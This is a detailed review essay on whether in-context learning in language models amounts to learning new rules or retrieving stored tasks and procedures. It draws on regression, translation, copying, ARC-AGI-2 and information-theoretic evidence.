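Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the other two. Given enough examples, the transformer trained on linear functions made about the same error on a quadratic function as a linear model fitted to the same examples. Its error also peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions, as it does in linear regression. The transformer was apparently fitting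 a linear function to the examples instead of learning the quadratic one.

A transformer trained on all three families did about as well on unfamiliar functions as the best of the three specialists. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning selects a familiar family and fits a member of it to the examples. This is consistent with a result from Garg and colleagues, whose transformer trained only on small neural networks but could also learn linear functions from a prompt, with its error falling to 0.01 after 100 examples. Small neural networks can imitate linear functions, so the linear functions were not outside its training family.

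These results are compatible with those of Raventós and colleagues, because a transformer can learn to fit any line without learning to fit every kind of curve. Success on new coefficients is evidence against task retrieval, since no stored mapping gives the right answers. The failures on other families of functions are consistent with procedure retrieval, since the networks kept applying the methods they had learned in training.

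#### Unseen labels

Wang and colleagues also reinterpreted the tests with arbitrary labels. A model that can already judge reviews could find an example with the same sentiment as the new review and copy its label. To simulate this, they trained transformers on a task in which a linear rule sorted the inputs into classes and a shift, constant within each prompt, determined each class's label vector. The transformer had to work out the rule, find an example in the right class, and copy its label.

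Transformers trained on a wider range of shifts did better with labels they had never seen. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, training on more labels no longer helped, even though the correct label was usually in the prompt. They conclude that models succeed with unseen labels through a form of retrieval, not by learning a new task. They draw a similar conclusion from tests on Llama models.

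These transformers performed retrieval only in a broad sense. The coefficients of the linear rule were new in each prompt, so the transformer had to estimate them before it could find a matching example. It retrieved a label from the prompt and a method from its training, but not the mapping itself. The experiment still weakens one argument for task learning, because it shows that a model can handle arbitrary labels without learning a new way to classify the inputs. When GPT-3 learned from the prompt that "0" meant praise, it might have used its existing judgement of sentiment and looked up the label.

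### The distribution of training tasks

The number of tasks on a list doesn't measure how often unusual ones occur. Azizian and Hasan studied this theoretically and on simulated random processes. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme tasks are rare but not negligible. Far from the centre of one such distribution, doubling a task's distance from the centre makes it only about eight times rarer. On a standard bell curve, going from 3 to 6 standard deviations makes a task about 730,000 times rarer.

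This helps explain the earlier trade-off between task selection and generalisation. Heavy tails give some prior weight to unusual tasks, but a few extreme ones can probably have a large effect on a small training set. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between training error and error on new data. Under suitable conditions, their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so quadrupling the number halves the bound. Heavy tails make those conditions harder to meet.

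The match between training and test inputs matters too. Wang and colleagues extended Lin and Lee's idealised predictor to functions outside its training tasks. They show that a training task gets more weight the better it predicts the outputs in the prompt and the more closely its usual inputs resemble those in the prompt. In one calculation, four tasks fitted the outputs about equally badly, and the predictor gave the most weight to the one with the most similar inputs. A model could therefore select a task partly because its usual inputs resemble those in the prompt, even if another task fits the outputs slightly better. Garg and colleagues' network failed on larger inputs, which also shows that a model can fail on a familiar function when the inputs have changed.

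### What changes with natural text

Raventós and colleagues could count their training tasks because each task was a vector, but there is no such way to count the tasks in a web-scale corpus. For example, translating recipes and translating contracts might be one task or two. Their threshold of about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks therefore has no direct counterpart in a language model, and even among small networks it changed with the architecture and the number of inputs. They suggest their results may mean that language models can solve many tasks that differ considerably from their training text, but they did not test this.

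The small networks were also trained much more directly on the skill being tested than language models are. Every training prompt was a clean series of inputs and outputs from one task, as in the test. Ordinary text contains few such series, so a language model has to develop the skill from looser patterns, which could make a general method harder to acquire. But text also contains a far wider range of patterns than a list of linear functions, so a language model might acquire many more methods.

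Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiments with lines and waves using tokens, as a language model would need. They divided the numbers into ranges and gave each range its own token. The network hardly learned anything in training, so they could not test whether it had the same limits.

Finally, the distinction between new coefficients and a new family is clear for lines and waves but not for language. If a model has learned a general method for adding in any base, base 9 is just a new setting of that method, and the regression results suggest that the model could pick it up from examples. If the model has only learned a method specific to base 10, adding in base 9 belongs to a new family, and the results on sums of lines and waves suggest that the model would struggle. We can't tell from the task alone which case applies, because it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

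## Can large language models learn a new rule from the prompt?

An experimenter can ask a large language model questions that no pretraining text could have answered, such as questions about a newly generated table of numbers or a language with almost no written record. If the model answers correctly, it must have used the prompt. The dispute is over how much it took from the prompt and how much came from skills it already had.

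### Fitting numbers from 50 examples

The networks of Garg and colleagues could fit a line because they had practised on millions of them. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tried similar problems on 12 language models that had trained on general text, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each prompt gave 50 examples in a plain layout, like this one with invented numbers:

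```
Feature 1: 0.52
Feature 2: -1.31
Feature 3: 0.08
Output: 27.04
```

Here the output is 52 times the first feature, and the other two features have no effect. The model had to predict the output for new feature values. The researchers drew the feature values from a bell curve and the hidden multipliers from between 0 and 100. They repeated every test 100 times with new numbers.

These are some average errors when only one of three features mattered. Always guessing the average output would give an error of about 40.

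| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 probably could not have done much better. The researchers rounded the features to two decimal places, which shifts each one by 0.0025 on average. The average multiplier is 50, so this rounding gives an error of 0.125, about the same as linear regression's.

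Beating a random forest is weak evidence here because random forests predict in steps, so they follow a straight line poorly when they have only 50 points. The researchers also left all the standard methods at their default settings. The comparison with nearest neighbours, which averages the outputs of the most similar examples, is more informative. Claude 3, GPT-4 and two open models beat nearest neighbours on all four linear datasets, so they must have done more than copy the output of a similar example.

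A defender of retrieval can reply that the models had learned a general way of fitting lines, or something close to it, in pretraining. To make familiarity less likely, Vacareanu and colleagues also wrote new functions, such as a rising line with two waves added:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx ÷ 100) + 10 cos(6πx ÷ 100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function, a rising line with regular swings, were language models. Yadlowsky and colleagues' small networks, trained on lines and waves separately, had failed on sums of the two, so broader pretraining seems to have given language models more flexible methods. But the function also resembles many real series, such as seasonal sales. The language models did poorly when the outputs came from small neural networks with random weights, which resemble nothing people write about, although they generally still beat simple guesses. This fits the idea that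 language models apply procedures suited to common patterns.

Vacareanu and colleagues found that the models' stated reasoning sometimes disagreed with the predicted number, so these explanations don't identify the procedure the models used. The results are strong evidence against task retrieval, since no stored mapping contains the hidden multipliers, but they provide much less evidence about whether the method of finding those multipliers was new.

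### Why do hundreds of examples help?

If a prompt only tells a model which task to do, accuracy should level off after a few examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy often keeps rising for much longer, using five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. In one, Banking-77, the model sorts messages from bank customers into 77 kinds, such as "top up failed". For a version of Llama 2 7B that accepts long prompts, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets.

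The large number of labels accounts for part of this. A prompt with ten examples omits at least 67 of the 77 banking labels, and even 1,000 examples provide only about 13 per label. Some of the improvement may therefore come from showing the model what the labels are, which a defender of task retrieval would count as identifying the task. On the dataset with 151 labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B stopped improving fairly early, and part of their gain came from giving fewer invalid labels.

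Another explanation for the gains, from Bertsch and colleagues, is that the model looks up similar examples in the prompt. They compared random examples with examples that a search program picked for sharing words with the test message. On Banking-77, the program's picks did 51.5 points better than random ones with one example in the prompt, but only 4.9 points better with 1,500. A long random prompt probably works well because it is likely to contain a message similar to the test message.

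They also restricted the model's attention so that examples could draw information only from nearby examples, while the test message could still draw on all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, so the model doesn't seem to need to combine all the examples into one overall rule. But the examples aren't independent, because sorting 1,169 of them by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. This suggests that the model benefits from having examples with different labels close together.

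This kind of lookup differs from task retrieval because the model takes the label from the prompt and uses an ability learned in pretraining to judge which messages are similar. Wang and colleagues had proposed much the same account of how models handle arbitrary labels. This account fits numerical regression less well, since the language models did better there than a method that relies on similar examples.

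In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues also found gains from prompts with hundreds of examples or more. Their tests included abstract numerical problems as well as tasks in ordinary language. According to *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), they showed that long prompts can reduce biases from pretraining. This reduction is hard to explain if the examples only select a task, because the model would then keep the biases it already had.

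More examples don't always help. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a science quiz fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then declined gradually. Bertsch and colleagues saw almost no such declines, but they had left out tasks on which models scored near zero or got worse even with short prompts, so their results describe tasks on which examples already helped.

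### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

In the French translation test, GPT-3 had already learned French in pretraining. Testing on Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, removes most of that advantage because the language has "virtually no web presence" (*Cartridges*, 2025). Tanzer and colleagues built the Machine Translation from One Book benchmark around Kalamang. The model receives a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs, and has to translate between Kalamang and English.

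Models did much better with this material than without it, and some people took this as evidence that a model can learn a language by reading its grammar. However, the grammar book also contains more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations to see which had helped.

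They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, on 100 sentences. The scores are in chrF++, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its short sequences of letters and words overlap with those in a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
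| Book's translated sentences and words | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Book's sentences, with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Book's sentences, word list and 400 more pairs, no explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

For translation into English, the translated material alone works slightly better than the whole book, although it makes up less than a fifth of its text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scores 3.6 points higher, but the gap falls to 0.7 points when the translated sentences come with notes on the meaning of each part.

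The explanations alone double the score for translation into Kalamang, but they also mention Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test vocabulary in a prompt predicted the scores well, and that the explanations added nothing significant beyond those words. The analysis covers few prompts, so it could miss a modest benefit from the grammar.

They also trained a small translation model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentence pairs. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Translating into English, it scored 28.6, compared with 33.1 for Gemini with the same pairs in its prompt. Gemini's training on much more English probably helped.

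These results are hard to reconcile with task retrieval. Gemini could hardly translate Kalamang without the material in the prompt, so it must have taken the word meanings from there. It also did more than replace words one at a time. A mechanical word-for-word translation into Kalamang scored 18.9, about ten points less than Gemini scored with only a word list. A defender of procedure retrieval could say that Gemini had learned how to use glossaries and sentence pairs from its training text, where both are common.

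There is much less evidence that Gemini learned Kalamang's grammatical rules from the book's explanations of them. Aycock and colleagues tested this more directly by asking it to tell real sentences from scrambled ones and to label the grammatical parts of words. The best prompts contained the translated sentences and a long list of standard grammatical features, such as word order, with Kalamang's value for each. On the labelling task, this combination scored 46.1%, the sentences alone 45.4%, and the book's explanations alone 21.0%. Adding the list improved scores on the scrambled-sentence test by up to three points. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information if it is in a suitable form. However, the gains are small, and the labelling test contained only 447 words.

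Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, answered without reasoning at length. A newer model might work through a grammatical rule step by step and apply it, as a person with a textbook would. The test sentences were also short and easy, so grammar could make less difference to the results.

### Does in-context learning meet a definition of learning?

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning is learning in a mathematical sense, then tests how good it is. The argument starts from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers. A learner sees some labelled examples and then labels a new set of inputs, E. In de Wynter's version, it has learned the task if

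P(error on E ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for new inputs from any distribution. The error is the share of wrong labels. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the learner has to get at least 90% of the labels right on at least 95% of test sets.

This definition sets no conditions on how the learner works or where it stores information. A language model with labelled examples in its prompt takes a new input and produces a label, so it qualifies as a possible learner even though its weights stay the same. Experiments have to show whether it meets the bound on a given task.

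The formal argument doesn't rule out retrieval, because PAC measures how accurate a learner is, and a model that picked the right task from a stored list could meet the same bound. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, had already used a PAC framework to support something close to the retrieval view. They assumed that the pretraining data is a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that a model can efficiently learn those tasks from a prompt, but concluded that in this setting the model identifies the task more than it learns it.

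De Wynter also predicts that the wording of the instruction will hardly matter when the prompt contains enough examples. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which the instruction contributes one factor to the probability of an answer and each example contributes another.

#### The tasks and controls

The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. A program generated all the items, using arbitrary symbols and as little ordinary language as possible. De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the correct rule should score at most about 95%. A much higher score would suggest memorisation.

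Some prompts contained only examples. Others added a description of the task, a formal specification, an instruction the model had helped improve, or worked steps. In another version, de Wynter replaced the description with random words.

The next table gives the highest average accuracy over the models, the highest accuracy of any one model, and the accuracy of the best simple classifier, where there was one. All figures are in per cent.

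| Task | Average | Best model | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | 93 | – |
| Is a vending machine's final balance correct? | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Does a string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Do some moves connect two parts of a path in a maze? | 77 | 83 | – |
| Do adding and removing symbols give the stated result? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
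| Do some moves lead out of a maze? | 63 | 70 | – |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16 | 20 | – |

Every task except the last has two possible answers, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Against that baseline, the models nearly mastered the first task but did only moderately well at recognising a reversed string. Calculating the balance was much harder than checking it, but this comparison is less fair because a guess is very unlikely to give the exact amount.

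#### What the examples contributed

On seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 examples, many more than in a typical few-shot prompt. Accuracy rose with more examples under every kind of prompt. The random-word instructions did badly at first, but with enough examples they came close to the ordinary ones, as the Bayesian argument predicts. Random words can't describe a task, so the models must have been using the examples.

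However, the size of these gains is misleading. With two examples and no description, the models averaged 9% at connecting two parts of a maze path, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so most of these responses were probably in the wrong format. With 100 examples, the average reached 77%. The rise from 9% to about 50% could come entirely from learning how to answer, much as GPT-3 had improved when it stopped printing blanks instead of translations. Only the remaining 27 points require the models to have distinguished correct moves from incorrect ones.

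The best prompts usually described the task as well as giving examples, and only one of the nine best averages came from examples alone. Checking whether the number of zeros is even, or whether one string reverses another, is a standard computer science exercise, and the pretraining data of all four models surely included such exercises. The arbitrary symbols make memorised answers unlikely, but a model could still recall the rule and apply it to new symbols. High scores with a description therefore don't show that the model learned a new rule.

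Another test with GPT-4o also supports the retrieval view. When de Wynter used only examples whose correct answer was "no", average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mixture, although it varied more. Examples that all have the same answer can't show where the boundary between "yes" and "no" lies, so GPT-4o must have got much of that information from the description or its training, as in the tests where models still performed reasonably well with random labels.

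#### Changes in the data

To test whether the models had learned a general rule, de Wynter changed how the program generated the test items, for instance by changing the size of the mazes, but kept the examples the same. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples. It fell most steeply for prompts with worked steps, at an average slope of −1.4, compared with −0.4 for examples alone. Worked steps had given the best average on four tasks, so the prompts that helped most on familiar data could also lose the most accuracy when the data changed.

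De Wynter concludes that models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt rather than the full relations that define the task. This may be true, but the models' decline in performance when the data changed doesn't establish it. The simple classifiers also got worse, except on the even-zeros task, and nobody denies that those classifiers learn. Valiant's framework normally requires accuracy only on new items from the same distribution as the training examples. De Wynter requires success on any distribution, a stricter standard that many ordinary learning algorithms would fail.

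On average, the language models did worse than the best simple classifier on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tested both, but the best individual language model beat it on all of them except even zeros. The classifiers trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models had at most 100 in the prompt, so these scores don't show how the methods would compare with equal numbers of examples. The language models' pretraining may have made up for some of that difference.

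De Wynter's assessment seems to have become less favourable between versions. In an abstract on Microsoft's website, De Wynter calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm" with limits, but mentions only the limits in the abstract of the final version. The experiments support the moderate reading that examples can improve accuracy well beyond what the format explains, but that the result depends heavily on the task. De Wynter left out reasoning models and expects them to do better, though still unevenly.

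### Copying and sorting random words

A model tested on a familiar rule may recall it from pretraining instead of learning it from the prompt. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) therefore used patterns of randomly chosen tokens, which are extremely unlikely to occur in any training text. Two of the researchers, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, had earlier argued that emergent abilities come from in-context learning and memory. The 2025 paper examines whether in-context learning is itself a form of memory.

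In the simplest task, the prompt contains a random sequence, some unrelated tokens, and then the sequence again without its last token, which the model has to supply. Pythia models with at least 410 million weights got between 93% and 100% right. Because the sequences were random, the models can't have been relying on memorised ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than recall of training text, which contradicts the strongest reading of the correlations that Golchin and colleagues found.

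Copying is a very simple rule, though. A harder task gave the model lists of four random words, each followed by the word at a certain position, and then a new list. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of two models:

| Word to copy | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

Picking one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time. Pythia did no better than chance at copying the second word and only slightly better at copying the third, although "copy the second word" is hardly more complicated than "copy the fourth". Perhaps ordinary text gives a model far more practice at using the beginning or end of a list than its middle.

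In another task, a particular random word in a list determined the label. Pythia 12B scored 99.4% when the lists contained no distracting words and 66.9% when they contained ten. Even with only two possible labels, the lower score suggests some success at finding the relevant word, but a program that followed the rule exactly would not lose accuracy when distracting words were added.

Models also did worse with rarer tokens, even on the copying task. Niu and colleagues estimated how common each token was in the training data from its position in the model's vocabulary, because the usual method of building a vocabulary adds common sequences first. For Pythia 12B, the correlation between a token's position and accuracy was −0.76. During training, the ability to copy appeared first for common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens later narrowed but didn't close.

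Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely symbolic algorithm, which would copy any token equally well. The result contradicts Olsson and colleagues' claim that models complete such patterns "regardless of what A and B are". But, as with GPT-J's arithmetic, a general procedure could produce more mistakes on rare tokens if the network represents them less precisely. Either way, the models can apply some rules to material they have never seen, and pretraining affects which rules they can use and how reliably they use them.

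### The same examples in a prompt and in training

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the same examples in the same order. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, is clearly a form of learning. If a model behaves the same way when it reads the examples in its prompt, in-context learning is harder to explain as recall alone.

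Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and the labels were the meaningless words "Baz" and "Rud". If we plot each pair as a point on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels, and the angle of the line determines the rule. At 45 degrees, the label depends roughly on which number is larger, and at 0 or 90 degrees it depends on only one of the numbers. The main model was Llama 3 8B, with up to 200 examples per label.

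Prompting and fine-tuning led to similar accuracy on new pairs, and accuracy rose at a similar speed, but the mistakes differed. With only a few examples in its prompt, the model tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example. Its answers were also biased towards the rule about which number is larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. The angle that best fitted its answers was too large when the true line was at 30 degrees and too small when it was at 60. Traces of both tendencies remained with 200 examples per label. Fine-tuning also worked better at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, but its bias towards 45 was weaker.

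This looks like a mixture of retrieval and learning. The model seems to start with familiar rules, such as comparing two numbers, and then fit the examples more closely as it gets more of them. Lin and Lee had described a similar shift in GPT-4's answers to sums with an unfamiliar operator. The 30-degree rule is new in the sense that hardly anyone would write it down, but the model still starts with a bias towards some rules over others.

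The order of the examples also affected the model's answers. When "Baz" and "Rud" alternated strictly, the model gave every new pair the label that came next in the alternation, regardless of the numbers, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. The model was following a real pattern in the prompt, but not the rule the researchers intended. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

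Fine-tuning also made the model's internal activity similar for all pairs with the same label, while prompting preserved more of the differences between individual pairs. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this could explain the different mistakes, but they did not test this by altering the activity. They found the same general patterns in Qwen and Gemma models, several of which learned the task less well than Llama 3 8B despite being newer or larger.

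On more realistic tasks, whether prompting or fine-tuning works better depends on the amount of data. Bertsch and colleagues found that when examples were scarce, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by changing few weights. On most of their datasets, though, fine-tuning all the weights on many more examples than a prompt could hold gave the best results.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the rapid rise in scores

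Most of the tests so far use rules that are easy to state, such as copying a word or separating points with a line. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses more varied rules, which differ from puzzle to puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. There are far too few pairs to find the rule by statistics alone.

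The best score on the benchmark rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026. The earlier score seemed to show that language models could hardly deal with unfamiliar rules. The general claim that models fail whenever they have to infer a rule they haven't seen no longer holds for puzzles of this kind. If the test puzzles stayed out of the training data, the models probably didn't reach such a high score by recalling memorised answers either.

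The score doesn't isolate what the examples contribute, because the systems that achieved it reason at length before answering. A model can write down a possible rule, check it against each pair, and try another if it doesn't fit. Its weights don't change, so this still fits the broad definition of in-context learning. But in the experiments by de Wynter and by Niu and colleagues, models mostly had to answer straight away, and a model that fails at that might succeed after thousands of tokens of reasoning. If so, most of the improvement since 2025 could come from better search and checking rather than a better ability to absorb a rule from examples.

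The systems may also have trained on similar puzzles. Practice puzzles are public, and developers can generate many more. A program can check a finished grid, so the format suits reinforcement learning. A rule that is new to a person could then be a small variation on rules that appeared thousands of times in a model's training. Even so, the model might not be solving the puzzle from memory. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, small networks trained on enough different functions learned a method that also worked on functions outside the training set. Training on enough grid puzzles could likewise teach a model a general method for solving them.

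Many of the rules also break down into familiar operations, such as rotating a shape, counting objects or filling an enclosed area. A defender of retrieval could argue that the model selects from combinations of these. But enough operations would produce a vast number of combinations, so the model would still need the examples to find the right one, and a way to search without trying them all.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the same model with and without written reasoning, before and after training on grid puzzles, and on rules that use operations missing from the practice set. They could also swap the output grids between examples. A model that infers the rule from the pairs should then fail, while one that recognises a puzzle from how its grids generally look might still succeed.

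## Could any evidence refute the retrieval view?

Suppose a model works out a rule from its prompt, and nobody can find that rule in its training text. A defender of the retrieval view can still say that the model retrieved a general procedure for working out rules. This reply is always available, because a model with frozen weights can only process a prompt in ways it acquired in training. Pan and colleagues allowed for this reply when they granted that task learning might be an advanced kind of recognition.

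This reply protects the retrieval view from refutation by removing its disagreement with the rival view that models learn from context. People who hold the rival view also believe that models acquire the ability to do so in pretraining. If "a procedure for learning new rules" counts as a stored item, both views predict the same answer to every prompt and differ only over whether to call the process "retrieval". A model that uses such a procedure still has to get the new rule from the prompt.

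### How much did the prompt supply?

The two claims come apart again if we ask where the information in the answers came from. Suppose an experimenter takes ten items and ten labels, pairs them at random after the model's training has ended, and lists the pairs in a prompt. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible pairings, so singling one out takes

log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the model then gives the right label for every item, it took those 21.8 bits from the prompt, whatever procedure it used. The weights can't have contained them, because the pairing didn't exist when training stopped.

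Task retrieval gives the prompt a much smaller role, because choosing from a list of N tasks takes at most log₂ N bits, or 1 bit for two tasks and 10 bits for 1,024. To get 21.8 bits by selection, the model would need a list with a separate task for every possible pairing. Even if the weights contain such a list implicitly, as a defender could argue, the list contains no information about which pairing is right.

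*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* includes a real test of this kind. The researchers paired class names with random tokens and gave LLaMA2 70B 32 examples, which always included the pair they then asked about. On a dataset with 14 classes, the model's average F1 score was 59.8%, where guessing would give about 7%. If we treat that score as accuracy, the error rate e is 0.402, and a standard bound called Fano's inequality gives the least information the model can have taken from the prompt for each question:

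log₂ 14 − h(e) − e × log₂ 13 ≈ 3.81 − 0.97 − 1.49 = 1.35 bits

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given answer is right. A perfect score would require all 3.81 bits, and a linear model trained on the same kind of examples scored 99.9%. LLaMA2 therefore got information from the prompt but used it unreliably. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) proposes a related way to split the value of a context, into bits about the question, a correction to the model's prior, and a loss in decoding.

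The network may also represent the kind of task separately from the particular pairs. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) copied internal activity from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. This could transfer the information that names go with sports without transferring which sport went with which name.

### Does copying count as learning?

Reproducing a random list of pairs only requires copying. Learning usually means handling cases that the examples didn't include, and random pairs can't test this because ten of them give no information about an eleventh item. A test of generalisation therefore needs a rule that covers new inputs. The experimenter also has to choose the rule at random after training, so that the weights can't already contain it.

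The arithmetic test that Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 could be adapted to provide such evidence. Their operator always added one to the ordinary sum, which GPT-4 could surely do already. An experimenter could instead draw the extra number at random from 1 to 1,024 and ask only for sums whose answers appeared nowhere in the prompt, so that GPT-4 couldn't copy them. To answer correctly every time, GPT-4 would need to get 10 bits of information from the examples. Its ability to add and to find the extra number would still come from pretraining, but the number itself would come from the prompt.

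Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, ran a test in which copying an example and applying the prompt's rule give different answers. Here is one of their prompts:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", which combines the endings for "big" and "many". A model that copies the endings of the closest example, "big one zud", would write "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't solve the task with a fixed mapping stored in its weights.

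Yang and colleagues measured a model's preference by dividing the probability of the copied answer by the combined probability of the copied and correct answers. Of the 17 models tested, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of that total and eight gave it at most 30%. Size did not separate them, since Pythia with 12 billion weights gave the copied answer the higher probability, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion gave it to the correct form. The models that got it right joined endings from the prompt in a combination that the prompt never showed.

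Further training can teach a model to combine endings. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining a model with 1.7 billion weights, replacing 3% of the text with documents that contain definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to near zero. In a smaller model, this training worked even when the questions only required combinations that the documents had already shown on another word.

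The benefit was narrow, though. Training five larger models on these documents did not generally improve their performance on other tests of combining rules. A different set of exercises, which defined labels and terms, raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on a dataset of question types but didn't help with the endings. These results support a refutable version of procedure retrieval, in which models get the content from the prompt but can only use it in ways that their training rewarded. If practice with endings had improved performance on every test, that would have counted against this version. The evidence is limited to models with up to 8 billion weights, and the training documents had the same format as the test.

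### A theorem in which identifying the task is enough

Wies and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. They based this on a theorem about an idealised kind of pretraining, in which each text is generated by drawing a hidden task from a fixed collection and then sampling from that task's distribution. The prompt's task comes from the same collection, and each demonstration is a text from that task's distribution, with the last token as the label. A model that has fitted this pretraining data well therefore already has good label probabilities for every task, and only has to identify the prompt's task.

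Demonstrations settle that quickly. For a typical prompt with k demonstrations, we can compare a rival task with the true one roughly as follows:

P(prompt | rival) ÷ P(prompt | true task) ≈ e^(−k(D − c))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence against the rival in one demonstration, and c is the evidence lost at the joins between examples. If D is 3 and c is 1, five demonstrations reduce the ratio to e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if the rival was 100 times as common in pretraining, the odds are still about 220 to 1 in favour of the true task.

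The theorem needs several conditions:

- Passages on either side of a line break are almost independent, given the task.
- No token's probability falls below a fixed minimum.
- Every task has at least some minimum prior probability.
- The tasks differ enough for the evidence to outweigh the effect of the joins.
- Each task's best label is clearly more probable than the alternatives.

Under these conditions, the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially as the allowed error and chance of failure shrink. Unlike Xie and colleagues' theorem, this one covers finite numbers of examples and imperfect pretraining.

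The result still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped. Each label is a single token with a guaranteed minimum probability, so a wrong one has a limited effect, and the inputs still point to the right task. This agrees with the small effect of random labels that Min and colleagues found. But in this setting the prompt only has to identify the task, because Wies and colleagues assume that the pretraining data contains the task's label rule. Their theorem shows that identification is enough when the task is in the pretraining mixture, but it cannot show that real prompts contain only such tasks. They leave tasks outside the mixture as an open question.

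Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider such tasks, which a model can't select directly but may be able to carry out as a series of familiar subtasks, with errors building up along the way. They assume the model already has a plan for this series and don't study how it would find one. The plan therefore supplies the information about what is new in the task, so a full explanation would have to include where the plan came from.

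An experimenter can't refute task retrieval just by describing a familiar task in unfamiliar words. Tong and colleagues give the example of "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but mostly "undo" in a model's coding data. In their analysis, one misleading instruction has a fixed effect, which enough demonstrations can outweigh if the model behaves roughly as the theory assumes.

### The Bayesian version makes a prediction that can fail

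*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents a way to test whether models follow Bayes' rule. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor has the martingale property, meaning that its forecast doesn't change, on average, when it generates more data for itself.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. After two heads and one tail, Bayes' rule gives the next toss a 3/5 probability of heads. If the predictor then simulates that toss, it gets heads with probability 3/5, which raises its forecast to 4/6, and tails with probability 2/5, which lowers it to 3/6. The average forecast is still 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5.

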